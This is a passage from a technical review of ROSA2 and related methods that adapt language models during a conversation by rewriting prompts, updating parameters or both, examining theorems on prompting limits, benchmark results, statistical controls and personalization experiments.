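A parameter update can still make the model act on information that is already in its context. The small model in the ROSA experiments, for instance, was bad at using the rejected answers in its context. An update lowers the probability of a rejected answer whether or not the model uses the rejection. If this is the adapter's main contribution, the adapter should help less with models that use their context well. ROSA's results on MATH are consistent with this, since the gain was 25 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter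 model and 11 for the 32-billion-parameter one, though the larger model also had less room to improve.

### What prompting cannot do

The redundancy argument would fail if parameter updates could produce behaviour that no prompt can. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that ordinary prompts, soft prompts (trained lists of numbers in place of words) and prefix-tuning (which adds trained lists inside the attention layers) are all strictly less expressive than training the whole model. This is because they can't change the relative attention that a layer gives to different parts of the content.

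If a layer gives two words attention of 0.6 and 0.4, and a prefix takes half of the total, the words are left with 0.3 and 0.2, which is the same ratio. The prefix can shift the layer's output, but it can't make the layer attend more to the second word than to the first. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can't teach a model tasks that require new attention patterns.

The limit is less strict in a model with many layers, where a shift in one layer's output changes what the next layer compares. In the experiments in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), prefix-tuning changed attention patterns significantly but still performed badly, so something else must cause its poor results. In 2024, Petrov and colleagues themselves published *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*. Positive results like this are compatible with the limit because they concern models with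 suitably chosen parameters, while a user has to work with the parameters the model already has. For a fixed single-layer model, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a dataset of two examples that no soft prompt can teach.

What the model learned in training also limits what a prompt can do. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks the model is facing. For example, if a model is trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, a prompt of mostly heads can make it expect a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. But no sequence of heads and tails can make it expect a coin that is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of heads, because evidence for one bias counts against the other. Genewein and colleagues conclude that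 only changing the parameters will work for targets like this.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that for some sets of questions, no fixed model can produce every possible set of answers from text prompts of reasonable length. This is plausible because there can be more possible sets of answers than prompts. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, but there are only 512 strings of nine binary symbols, so prompts of that length could not produce them all.

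This result applies to a single prompt that must work for a whole set of questions. ROSA2 rewrites the text separately for each problem, so the prompt can contain that problem's answer. If the user types "the answer is 42", almost any model can repeat it. In ROSA2, the critic's knowledge is usually the tighter limit.

Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. When rewriting the prompt stalls because the search is hard, a parameter update might be easier, even if a different prompt could in principle have worked.

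None of these limits shows that ROSA's kind of update can do what prompting can't. Petrov and colleagues compare prompting with training the whole model, whereas both versions of ROSA act after the last attention layer, so they leave every attention pattern unchanged for a given text. The hidden-state version only adds a fixed vector, much like the shift in output that a prefix can produce. There would be a stronger case that an adapter inside the attention layers can do things that prompting can't.

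## Experiments on tasks with a correct answer

None of the theorems shows that changing both context and parameters works better than changing one of them, so the case for ROSA2 depends on experiments. A proper test has four conditions: no adaptation, context only, parameters only, and both. If their accuracies are $A_0$, $A_x$, $A_\theta$ and $A_{x\theta}$, the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by

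$$E=(A_{x\theta}-A_0)-(A_x-A_0)-(A_\theta-A_0)=A_{x\theta}-A_x-A_\theta+A_0$$

A positive $E$ therefore means a superadditive gain.

### The four-way comparison

Wei and colleagues ran all four conditions with five models on seven benchmarks. Of these conditions, TextGrad changes only the context and ROSA changes only the parameters. Besides MATH, MMLU-Redux and HumanEval, the benchmarks include MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and two sets of translated maths problems. The table below shows nine of the 35 results. Accuracy within ten turns is in percent, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

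| Model, benchmark | Neither | Context | Parameters | Both | Lead over better single method | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 23.0 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 9.6 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH | 19.6 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 70.8 | 4.6 | −40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 47.0 | 54.8 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 17.8 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 48.8 | 1.0 | −27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 50.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 80.8 | 17.4 | +5.2 |
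| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 42.8 | 62.4 | 60.8 | 80.6 | 18.2 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 57.0 | 70.6 | 75.8 | 84.4 | 8.6 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH | 27.6 | 34.0 | 37.8 | 54.2 | 16.4 | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, HumanEval | 25.0 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 0.9 | −13.1 |

ROSA2 scores highest in all 35 comparisons, so the two changes are complementary on these benchmarks. Its lead over the better single method ranges from 0.2 to 18.2 points, with a median of 5.5.

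Superadditive gains are less common. $E$ is positive in 15 of the 35 comparisons, including all seven for Qwen2.5-0.5B but only one for Qwen3-0.6B, and its median is −1.4. "Profoundly synergistic" is therefore too strong as a general description.

The abstract's "up to 37.8%" is Qwen3-8B's gain on MATH-500 over no adaptation, in percentage points. The gain over TextGrad, the better single method, is 18.2 points. The abstract also gives a 40% reduction in turns. On MATH, Qwen3-8B averages 4.4 turns with ROSA2, which is 39% below the baseline's 7.2 and 30% below ROSA's 6.3. On the translated AIME problems, ROSA2 takes 7.7 turns and TextGrad takes 7.9.

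ROSA2's lower average number of turns partly reflects its higher accuracy, because the averages must count each unsolved problem as ten turns. Otherwise, the baseline could average 7.2 turns only if nearly all its later successes came at turn ten. If unsolved problems do count as ten turns, the baseline takes about 4.4 turns on the problems it solves and ROSA2 takes about 3.1.

### Ceiling effects

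$E$ is a harsh measure when the single methods already score well. For Qwen3-0.6B on MATH, adding both separate gains to the baseline gives 111.6%, so no method could have been superadditive there.

A fairer comparison allows for overlap. If each method fixes its share of the baseline's failures independently of the other, the share still unsolved after using both is

$$F=\frac{(1-A_x)(1-A_\theta)}{1-A_0}$$

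For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Redux, $F$ is $0.294\times0.242/0.430$, or about 0.165, so the predicted accuracy is 83.5%. ROSA2 scores 84.4%, so the negative $E$ there is about what ordinary overlap would produce. On MATH, ROSA2 with the same model scores 80.8%, well above the predicted 72.3%. ROSA2 exceeds the predicted accuracy in 20 of the 35 comparisons.

The ceiling doesn't explain the largest shortfalls, though. The formula predicts 85.3% for Qwen3-0.6B on MATH, but ROSA2 scores 70.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B on SuperGPQA, it predicts 66.0%, but ROSA2 scores 48.8%, only one point above ROSA alone. In both cases, rewriting and updating seem to fix mostly the same problems. A list of the problems each method solved would be easy to publish and would show whether they do.

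### Random seeds and a stronger text-only baseline

Wei and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-8B experiment on MATH with five random seeds. The means and standard deviations were 50.0 ± 5.3 for the baseline, 63.4 ± 1.7 for TextGrad, 62.2 ± 0.9 for ROSA and 80.8 ± 0.3 for ROSA2. ROSA2's lead over either single method is far larger than the variation between seeds.

The evidence for a superadditive gain is weaker, because $E$ includes the noisy baseline. If the runs are independent, the standard error of $E$ is

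$$\sqrt{\frac{5.3^2+1.7^2+0.9^2+0.3^2}{5}}\approx 2.5$$

An $E$ of 5.2 is then about two standard errors above zero, which is suggestive but not much to go on with five runs.

The baseline's standard deviation is oddly large. If the sample is again 500 problems, chance variation in the answers would produce a standard deviation of at most about 2.2 points, so something else probably differed between the baseline runs.

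Whether $E$ is positive also depends on which TextGrad prompt is used for the context-only condition. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues report that TextGrad scored 71.4% on MATH with a different prompt, instead of 63.4%. Against this baseline, ROSA2's lead falls from 17.4 points to 9.4, and $E$ changes from +5.2 to −2.8. This comparison may be unfair to ROSA2 if its own text step used the weaker prompt.

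The best-matched comparison uses Reflexion-style self-criticism, which scores 70.8% alone and 81.6% inside ROSA2, where ROSA's parameter updates are added. The updates add 10.8 points to a good text method, compared with 12.2 points on their own. This gain is substantial but looks additive. Rerunning all four conditions with the same text prompt and seeds would give a proper estimate of $E$.

### Switching methods at turn 5

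The switch experiment, also with Qwen3-8B on MATH, tests whether a second method helps after the first has stalled. One run starts with TextGrad, which here edits the system prompt, then freezes the prompt at turn 5 and starts updating parameters with ROSA. Another run does the reverse. Accuracy rises again after both switches, but ROSA2, which updates both the prompt and the parameters from the start, reaches a higher final accuracy than either run.

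Wei and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that each method had reached a structural limit. But almost any new method might cause a jump at turn 5. A method tends to be most productive in its first few turns, because it quickly solves the problems that suit it. By turn 5, TextGrad has solved the problems that suit it, so a switch to ROSA can bring quick gains on the remaining problems that suit ROSA.

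A useful control would be to switch from TextGrad to another text-only method, or to clear the conversation at turn 5 and continue with the same method. If accuracy recovered just as much, the recovery would be weak evidence that changing parameters helped.

ROSA2's higher final score doesn't show that simultaneous changes are better than sequential ones. In ten turns, ROSA2 can make nine text edits and nine parameter updates. The switch runs divide roughly the same nine opportunities between edits and updates, so they get about half as many of each. A sequential method with as many edits and updates as ROSA2 would be a fairer comparison.

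### The comparison with SDPO

SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization) is a rival method that uses text feedback to decide how to change the parameters. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers up to $n$. The model includes $n$, and the user replies "Don't include n". SDPO shows the model this feedback and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. The probability of the code that includes $n$ falls, while most of the rest hardly changes. SDPO then trains the model to produce these new probabilities without the feedback in its context.

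Let $x$ be the request, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to word piece $t$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}}(\theta)=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

with the second policy held fixed during the update. Unlike ROSA's update, which lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, this one can target the mistake.

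Wei and colleagues compared SDPO with ROSA2 on MATH, using Qwen3-8B and one answer per turn.

| Method | First-turn accuracy (%) | Accuracy within ten turns (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 15.8 | 50.0 | 7.2 |
| SDPO during the conversation | 15.8 | 53.6 | 6.7 |
| SDPO in prior training and during the conversation | 34.0 | 69.0 | 5.9 |
| ROSA2 | 15.8 | 80.8 | 4.4 |

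ROSA2 wins easily, even against a version of SDPO already trained on MATH problems. But SDPO probably had very little to learn from in this comparison. Hübotter and colleagues designed it for informative feedback, such as error messages from a failed program, and warn that it may not learn from uninformative feedback. If SDPO received only the stock message, which contains nothing about the mistake, we would expect its gain to be small.

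Answering only once per turn is less likely to be the problem. Hübotter and colleagues used batches of 16 answers in their own test on hard programming questions, but they found that batch size made little difference overall and that smaller batches helped when the number of attempts was low. SDPO reached a 22% chance of solving a very hard question with about a third as many attempts as independent sampling or ordinary conversation needed.

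Wei and colleagues could make the comparison fairer by giving SDPO the instruction that ROSA2's critic writes after each failure. Both methods would then have the same text, and the experiment would show which uses it better.

### Ten tries with an answer key

Wei and colleagues point out that automatic checking makes the feedback reproducible, and all the multi-turn methods get the same ten tries. But a method can also score well by producing varied answers until one passes.

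This is a serious problem for multiple choice. Someone who guesses at random among four options, without repeating a rejected one, solves every question within four turns and needs 2.5 turns on average. On MMLU-Redux, ROSA2 with Qwen3-8B does worse, solving 84.4% in an average of 4.1 turns. The gain from 57.0% to 84.4% could therefore come entirely from repeating fewer rejected options.

A simple control would be to delete each rejected option from the question and let the unadapted model choose from the rest. Another would be to score only the second attempt, where a random guess among the three remaining options is right a third of the time.

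For open-ended maths, ROSA2 needs the same control as ROSA, which is ten independent answers checked against the key. Hübotter and colleagues provide a suitable measure, discovery@$k$, the probability that at least one of the first $k$ attempts succeeds. It applies to both conversations and independent samples, and for independent samples it equals the standard measure pass@$k$. Their results show why ordinary conversation isn't a good substitute for this control. After 2,750 attempts at very hard programming questions, independent sampling had found a solution in 41.5% of cases and conversation in 35.6%.

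Wei and colleagues' figures put only loose limits on what independent sampling would score on MATH. If Qwen3-8B had the same 15.8% chance of solving each problem, ten independent tries would solve $1-0.842^{10}$, or 82.1%, of them. This is an upper limit because real problems differ in difficulty, which lowers the figure.

Another of Wei and colleagues' baselines, a majority vote over 16 independent answers, gives a lower limit. It scores 67.8%, and a vote can be right only if at least one of the 16 answers is right, so a checker would have found a correct answer for at least 67.8% of the problems. Since each extra answer adds less than the one before, the first ten must account for at least ten sixteenths of that, or about 42%. If the vote used the same prompt and settings, ten checked samples would therefore score between 42% and 82%, a range that includes both the baseline's 50.0% and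 ROSA2's 80.8%. ROSA2's advantage over plain repetition could be very large or almost nothing.

Unit tests are a more realistic checker, since a programmer can run them without knowing the solution. On HumanEval, ROSA2 scores 0.9 to 9.7 points higher than the better single method, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B the difference is 4.7 points, or about eight of the 164 problems. This is useful evidence that the combination helps in a setting where someone might want ten tries, though $E$ is close to zero for two of the five models and clearly negative for the other three.

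### Wrong answers or unreadable ones?

A first-turn accuracy of 15.8% on MATH is very low for Qwen3-8B. Without any adaptation, its average for a single attempt on MATH-500 is 61.7% in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and 84.2% in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026). The second figure is higher than ROSA2's score on the same benchmark after ten checked tries. Even Qwen3-1.7B, about a fifth of the size, starts at 65.6% in *GEOALIGN* (2026). *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), a study of Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, collected 4,300 MATH problems on which the untrained model got all eight sampled answers right.

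Wei and colleagues reply that official scores often rely on carefully chosen examples in the prompt or on majority votes, whereas their simple prompt imitates an ordinary user. They add that the relative gains are comparable because all their methods start from the same prompt. That is a good reason to compare methods within the paper, but it doesn't explain such a large gap. The 61.7% and 84.2% are averages over individual attempts, not votes.

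The earlier ROSA paper by Wei and colleagues also has higher baselines than the ROSA2 paper. Its figures imply a first-turn accuracy of about 43% for Qwen3-8B on MATH, compared with 15.8% in the ROSA2 paper. On MATH-500, the ROSA paper reports 58.8% for the baseline and 72.8% for ROSA, while the ROSA2 paper reports 42.8% and 60.8%. ROSA2 scores 80.6%, which is 18.2 points above the better single method in its own paper but only 7.8 points above the ROSA score in the earlier paper.

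The two papers also use "correction uplift" differently. Both define it in an equation as the share of first-turn failures that the model later solves. By that definition, the baseline's 70.0% uplift on MATH in the ROSA2 paper would imply an accuracy of at least 70%, but its reported accuracy is 50.0%. The figures instead fit the definition in a table caption, which is the share of solved problems that needed more than one turn. Recalculating with the equation and a first-turn accuracy of 15.8% gives 41% for the baseline (published as 70.0%), 57% for TextGrad (75.1%), 55% for ROSA (77.3%) and 77% for ROSA2 (81.4%). The published figures therefore understate ROSA2's lead over the other methods.

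First-turn accuracy is probably low because many responses contain no answer the checker can read. The checker accepts only a boxed answer, and in the polar-coordinates example, three of the six responses that Wei and colleagues print stop mid-sentence. These responses seem to have hit a length limit. If Qwen3's optional thinking mode was on, responses would be much longer, and a short limit would cut off many correct solutions.

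The multiple-choice results suggest the same thing. ROSA2's accuracy and uplift on MMLU-Redux imply that Qwen3-8B gets only 28 to 30% right at the first turn, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. The majority vote on MATH also suggests it. If 15.8% of individual responses are correct, the correct answer appears only about 2.5 times on average in a set of 16, yet it wins the vote on two thirds of the problems. That is easier to understand if most of the other responses contain no answer and so are not counted in the vote.

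ROSA2 may be good at fixing this kind of failure. Its critic can prompt the model for a shorter solution with a boxed result, and its parameter update can make another long, unfinished response less likely. Wei and colleagues say that ROSA2's reasoning becomes more concise and give this as one reason it saves time. A complete answer would help the user, but a longer response limit or a better prompt might produce one without any adaptation.

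Wei and colleagues could easily resolve this doubt by raising the length limit, counting the responses that end without an answer, and using a checker that also accepts unboxed results. They could also replace the stock message with a request for a short solution and a boxed answer. If ROSA2 still led the best single method by about ten points after these changes, that would be much stronger evidence that it improves the mathematics.

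Memorised test questions also complicate the results. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen3-8B still answers 32.4% of MATH-500 questions correctly when it sees only the first 80% of each question, and 9.0% when it sees only the first 40%. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3 models on MATH-500 but not on the newer AIME 2025, which is consistent with the older questions having been in the training data. Wei and colleagues included Qwen3 and DeepSeek models partly out of concern that Qwen2.5 had memorised test questions, but Qwen3 seems to have the same problem.

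Memorisation affects all four conditions, so it doesn't favour ROSA2 in particular, but some of the gain on MATH could come from helping the model recall a solution. AIME 2025 is a better test in this respect, and Wei and colleagues show ROSA2 continuing to improve there after the other methods level off. But it has only 30 problems, so one extra success raises the score by 3.3 points.

### Agents that operate computers

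Elimination and missing boxes matter much less for UI-TARS-7B, the agent model from the ROSA experiments, because there are too many possible action sequences to eliminate one by one and success depends on its actions. Wei and colleagues tested two versions of the model, one trained on demonstrations (SFT) and one trained further on preferences between pairs of responses (DPO).

| Model, benchmark | Neither (%) | Context (%) | Parameters (%) | Both (%) | $E$ (points) |
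|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, OSWorld | 13.2 | 13.7 | 17.8 | 23.6 | +5.3 |
| DPO, OSWorld | 14.8 | 14.9 | 18.0 | 24.4 | +6.3 |
| SFT, AndroidWorld | 27.6 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 35.3 | +3.7 |
| DPO, AndroidWorld | 28.9 | 28.7 | 31.7 | 36.6 | +5.1 |

(For the DPO model on OSWorld, Wei and colleagues print a joint gain of 10.6 points, which would make $E$ 7.3. But 24.4 minus 14.8 is 9.6, so $E$ is 6.3 unless one of the scores is a misprint.)

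In all four cases, the gain from changing both the text and the parameters exceeds the sum of the gains from changing each alone. This is the best evidence for synergy in either paper. Rewriting the text has almost no effect alone but seems to add four to six points when the parameters also change. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which they say turns a late, uninformative failure signal into specific corrections that guide the parameter update. In the algorithm, however, the critic can influence updates only through later attempts. Another possibility is that the unadapted agent keeps repeating the same actions regardless of the text, and the update makes it flexible enough to follow advice.

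The samples are small, with 369 tasks in OSWorld and 116 in AndroidWorld. If the four conditions were independent, $E$ would have a standard error of about 4 points on OSWorld and more than 8 on AndroidWorld. Using the same tasks in every condition should reduce the error, but Wei and colleagues report no repeated runs for the agents. The four results also aren't independent confirmations, since both models were tested on the same tasks.

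It is also unclear which kind of reward ROSA2 received. ROSA's four scores in this table match those in the ROSA paper for a graded reward. Wei and colleagues report scores about one point lower with a binary reward. The comparison therefore understates ROSA2's advantage if ROSA2 had only a binary reward. If it also had graded rewards, the experiment is weaker evidence about learning from only an acceptance or rejection.

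The agent results also don't include the number of attempts per task. An adapted agent needs at least two, because it has to fail once before it can learn from the failure, and the unadapted agent should get the same number. If TextGrad had extra attempts, its tiny gains suggest that they add little on their own. Repeating the experiment several times, with a stated number of attempts and the same reward in every condition, would show whether the synergy is real.

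## Fitting preferences when many answers are acceptable

On a maths benchmark, a yes-or-no reward contains nearly everything the user wants to tell the model. But a librarian who asks the model for a notice may accept one draft and still like another much better, and a yes-or-no reward doesn't record that preference.

### What rejections can identify

Suppose the model can write four notices. The librarian would accept a plain one-sentence notice or the same sentence with a cheerful greeting, but rejects the formal notice and then the apologetic one. With $\beta=1$ and exact updates, ROSA changes the probabilities as follows. The last row is the limit if the librarian could keep rejecting both notices forever.

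| Stage | Formal | Apologetic | Plain | Cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| After the first rejection | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| After the second rejection | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Exact rejections never change the relative odds of acceptable answers, so before rounding, the plain notice is exactly four times as likely as the cheerful one in every row. The limit is therefore the original policy restricted to the acceptable set, as Wei and colleagues point out in an appendix to the revised ROSA paper. The librarian would get the plain notice 80% of the time because it happened to be more likely under the original policy.

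That is fine if the librarian doesn't care which of the two notices goes on the door. But suppose the librarian's ideal policy is to use the cheerful notice 90% of the time and the plain one 10%. The model's divergence from that policy starts at 2.76. In general, exact rejections can reduce the divergence by at most $-\ln a$, however many there are, where $a$ is the probability of an acceptable answer at the start. Here $a$ is 0.20, so they can reduce it by at most 1.61, to 1.15.

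The same appendix has a formula for how much one rejection helps. If the rejected answer had probability $p$ and $C=1-e^{-1/\beta}$, the total probability of unacceptable answers falls by

$$\frac{a\,C\,p}{1-C\,p}$$

For the first rejection in the table, this is about 0.09. If the model had instead spread the same 0.80 evenly over 800 slightly different long notices, rejecting one would reduce the total by only about 0.0001. Exact rejections are therefore most useful when the model keeps making the same mistake.

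Learning from acceptances as well doesn't solve the problem. If the model has reached the limit in the table and the librarian accepts a plain notice, a reward of +1 raises the probability of that notice from 0.80 to about 0.92. The update reinforces whichever acceptable notice the model produces, usually the one that was already most likely. Graded scores can work better. If the plain notice scores 0 and the cheerful one scores 1, each update on a cheerful notice multiplies its odds against the plain one by $e$, about 2.7, so two such updates make it the more likely of the two.

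A real adapter doesn't follow these equations exactly, because similar answers share parameters. If the rejected formal notice began with "Dear visitors", the update may also make the cheerful greeting less likely, even though the librarian never objected to a greeting. Rejections can therefore change the odds between acceptable answers, but only as a side effect and not necessarily in the direction the user wants.

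### ROSA on hidden personas and open-ended requests

The main test of ROSA on personal preferences uses ALOE, a benchmark in which a model talks to simulated people whose personas it can't see. Wei and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with 100 personas for ten turns each. After every turn, GPT-5.6 scored from 1 to 5 how well the answer suited the persona. ROSA converted each score $s$ into a reward of $(s-3)/2$, which ranges from −1 to +1, and updated the parameters on both positive and negative rewards.

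The model started at 2.93 both with and without ROSA. By turn 4 it had reached 4.33 with ROSA and 3.21 without, and by turn 10 it had reached 4.99 and 4.70. These scores average to the 4.40 and 3.78 mentioned earlier. Most of ROSA's benefit was speed, since the unadapted model eventually met most of people's preferences using the conversation alone. That speed still matters a lot to a user who doesn't want to go through ten turns to get a notice written.

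An average of 4.99 over 100 people means that the judge gave 99 of them a 5 and one a 4, so the scale could not show further improvement. A more serious problem is that ROSA was evaluated with the same score it learned from. Updating towards answers that GPT-5.6 rates highly will raise GPT-5.6's ratings, whether or not the persona would have agreed with them. Testing with a second judge, whose scores ROSA did not learn from, would be fairer.

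ALOE also doesn't show what ROSA can learn from a plain yes or no, because its five-point scores can rank one acceptable answer above another, which yes-or-no feedback can't do. It would be easy to repeat the test with +1 for a score of 4 or 5 and −1 for anything lower.

Two smaller tests used Qwen3-0.6B. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, GPT-5.2 supplied a continuous reward and also scored the model, whose score rose from 60.36 to 75.57. This result has the same weakness as ALOE's. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, strict accuracy rose from 58.31% to 70.26%.

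IFEval is the better match for the theory of rejections. A huge number of answers satisfy a request for fewer than 50 words, and the program that checks them accepts them all equally. But the request states the constraint, so the model has no latent preference to infer. The gain suggests that ROSA can make a small model follow an instruction that is already in its prompt. The result would be easier to interpret if Wei and colleagues had stated how many attempts the model got in each condition.

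### Learning from the user's next message

When a librarian responds to a draft notice with "could it be a bit friendlier?", the message shows a preference for a friendlier version, even though both versions are acceptable. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies SDPO, the self-distillation method that did worse than ROSA2 on MATH, to ordinary messages like this one, without needing a reward.

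As before, SDPO recalculates the probability of each word piece in the answer with the feedback in view. Here the feedback is the user's reply, which the system adds to the original prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. Let $x$ be the conversation before the answer, $o$ the user's reply and $y_{<i}$ the answer up to word piece $y_i$. The learning signal is

$$A_i=\ln\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\ln\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

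The update makes word pieces with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, the user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the comma had a probability of 0.60 before the complaint and 0.03 after it, its $A_i$ would be $\ln 0.05$, about −3.0, while the word YES can keep its probability.

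The signal also stays close to zero when the user's reply is unrelated to the model's response. After a model drafted an email and the user asked for $27\times4$, nearly every $A_i$ was negligible. A few were slightly positive, as they might be if the user mildly approved of the email. A chat product therefore doesn't have to decide which messages count as feedback.

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the method should work. They assume that users choose their replies according to a hidden reward, and that the model with hindsight behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule:

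$$\pi(y\mid x,o)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y)$$

$p(o\mid x,y)$ is the probability that the user sends reply $o$ after answer $y$. Under assumptions they call idealised, they derive that the method implicitly maximises the hidden reward, apart from a normalisation term. Bayes' rule can also push the model in the wrong direction.

Suppose the model writes a long notice with probability 0.8 and a short one with probability 0.2, and the librarian replies "shorter, please" to 90% of long notices and 10% of short ones. Given that reply, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the long notice to $0.72/(0.72+0.02)$, about 0.97, because a complaint about length is good evidence that the notice was long. The normalisation term doesn't make the argument valid, since it depends on the answer and can change which answer ranks highest. The method seems to work in practice because the prompt tells the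 model to treat the reply as guidance, and a model trained to follow instructions then favours a short notice.

The experiments are more convincing than the theory. Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of the WildChat logs of real people using chatbots. These contained about 50,000 answers that were followed by another message from the user. Training on them raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges the answers, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its IFEval score from 83.9% to 85.0%. Its scores on creative writing, difficult prompts and general knowledge also rose slightly. Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult prompts.

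These gains came from the users' messages, not from copying the answers in the logs, many of which older OpenAI models had written. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval win rate fell by half, to 18.9%. The model learned from the users' messages what users in general complain about, but the experiment didn't fit it to any one person.

The tests of personal preferences also used simulated users, one of whom preferred concise, casual answers for beginners. Qwen3-4B learned from this user's replies to a series of summaries. On 256 new prompts, a judge then compared the adapted model's answers with the original model's. The adapted model won more than 85% of the comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted quickly.

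The most useful comparison is with a model that had the user's preferences in its prompt, which the trained model matched and sometimes beat. Parameter training may therefore add little when someone can write the preference down. It works without a written preference, but it took dozens of interactions to gain what one sentence could have provided immediately.

### A written profile and parameter updates together

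ROSA2's main results come from tasks where a program can check success, so they don't show whether combining text and parameter changes helps with preferences. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Its method, HypReflect, keeps a written list of hypotheses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. For the librarian, the list might include "prefers one-sentence notices (4)" and "dislikes apologies (3)".

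The model writes a separate list for each stretch of the conversation history. It then compares up to five lists at a time, merges hypotheses that agree, drops those that later evidence contradicts, and produces a refined list. This final list goes into the context, and the model trains on the user's reactions much as SDPO does. With $H$ as the list, the signal becomes

$$A_i=\ln\pi(y_i\mid x,H,o,y_{<i})-\ln\pi(y_i\mid x,H,y_{<i})$$

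Because $H$ appears in both terms, the training can concentrate on what the reply adds to the profile.

Hwang and colleagues tested each part on a flight recommendation task. A simulated traveller repeatedly chooses between flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model must predict a later choice. Some travellers have odd tastes, such as preferring long flights, so common sense can mislead the model. In all four conditions, the model sees at least the traveller's recent choices. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, and $E$ is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains, in percentage points.

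| Model | Neither | Written hypotheses | Parameter training | Both | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 40.9 | 47.9 | 61.8 | 62.3 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 40.3 | 42.0 | 73.8 | 74.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7 | 46.8 | 74.4 | 76.0 | −3.5 |

Parameter training produces nearly all of the gain. Adding hypotheses to it raises scores by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, and $E$ is negative for all three models. The test covers 624 travellers with 20 questions each, so chance in the answers alone gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. The two smaller gains could easily be due to chance. The third looks real, unless results vary enough between training runs to explain it.

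The parameters can't have stored any one traveller's tastes, because Hwang and colleagues trained on travellers whose tastes often conflict. The model must instead have learned how to infer a taste from a series of choices. Consistent with this, the two Qwen models still predicted about 62% of hotel choices after parameter training on flights alone, and about 64% with the full method. The individual's preferences stay in the context, as raw choices or as hypotheses, while the parameters hold a general skill. Tiwari and colleagues recommend a similar split between context and parameters, while ROSA2's is quite different.

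Training also improved the profiles. When Hwang and colleagues gave the trained models' final hypotheses to the untrained versions, accuracy rose to between 48.8% and 55.1%, about seven points higher than with the untrained models' own hypotheses. So part of the benefit of changing the parameters can be passed to an untrained model as text.

A poorly maintained profile can be worse than none. One alternative keeps a single running list and revises it after each stretch of history, but early errors can persist and recent choices can overwrite older evidence. With Gemma4-4B, parameter training scored 57.3% with this kind of list and 61.8% without a list. A running summary scored lower than both, at 50.5%.

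On HiCupid, a benchmark in which users mention facts about themselves over several conversations, the combination has a clearer advantage. Parameter training alone beat the original model in 57.3% to 69.7% of comparisons, and adding hypotheses raised this by 1.4 to 4.4 points. But the training used the users' actual profiles as the extra information instead of a next message, and a live system wouldn't have those profiles.

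### Personal adapters and stored history

A system can remember a user from one week to the next by adding old conversations to the context or by keeping an adapter trained on them. Hwang and colleagues came close to comparing the two methods in a test with eight simulated users, each with three preferences about writing style. They trained a separate adapter for each user across 250 interactions, and gave the untrained model the relevant history in its context.

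The adapters won between 84.5% and 89.0% of comparisons on new prompts, depending on the base model. The history contained many direct complaints, for instance that an opening sentence was "unnecessary fluff", but the untrained model often failed to act on them. Adding refined hypotheses changed the adapters' win rates by −0.7, +4.4 and +1.3 points. Adapters trained on raw history still got worse in later interactions, even when the history limit rose from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

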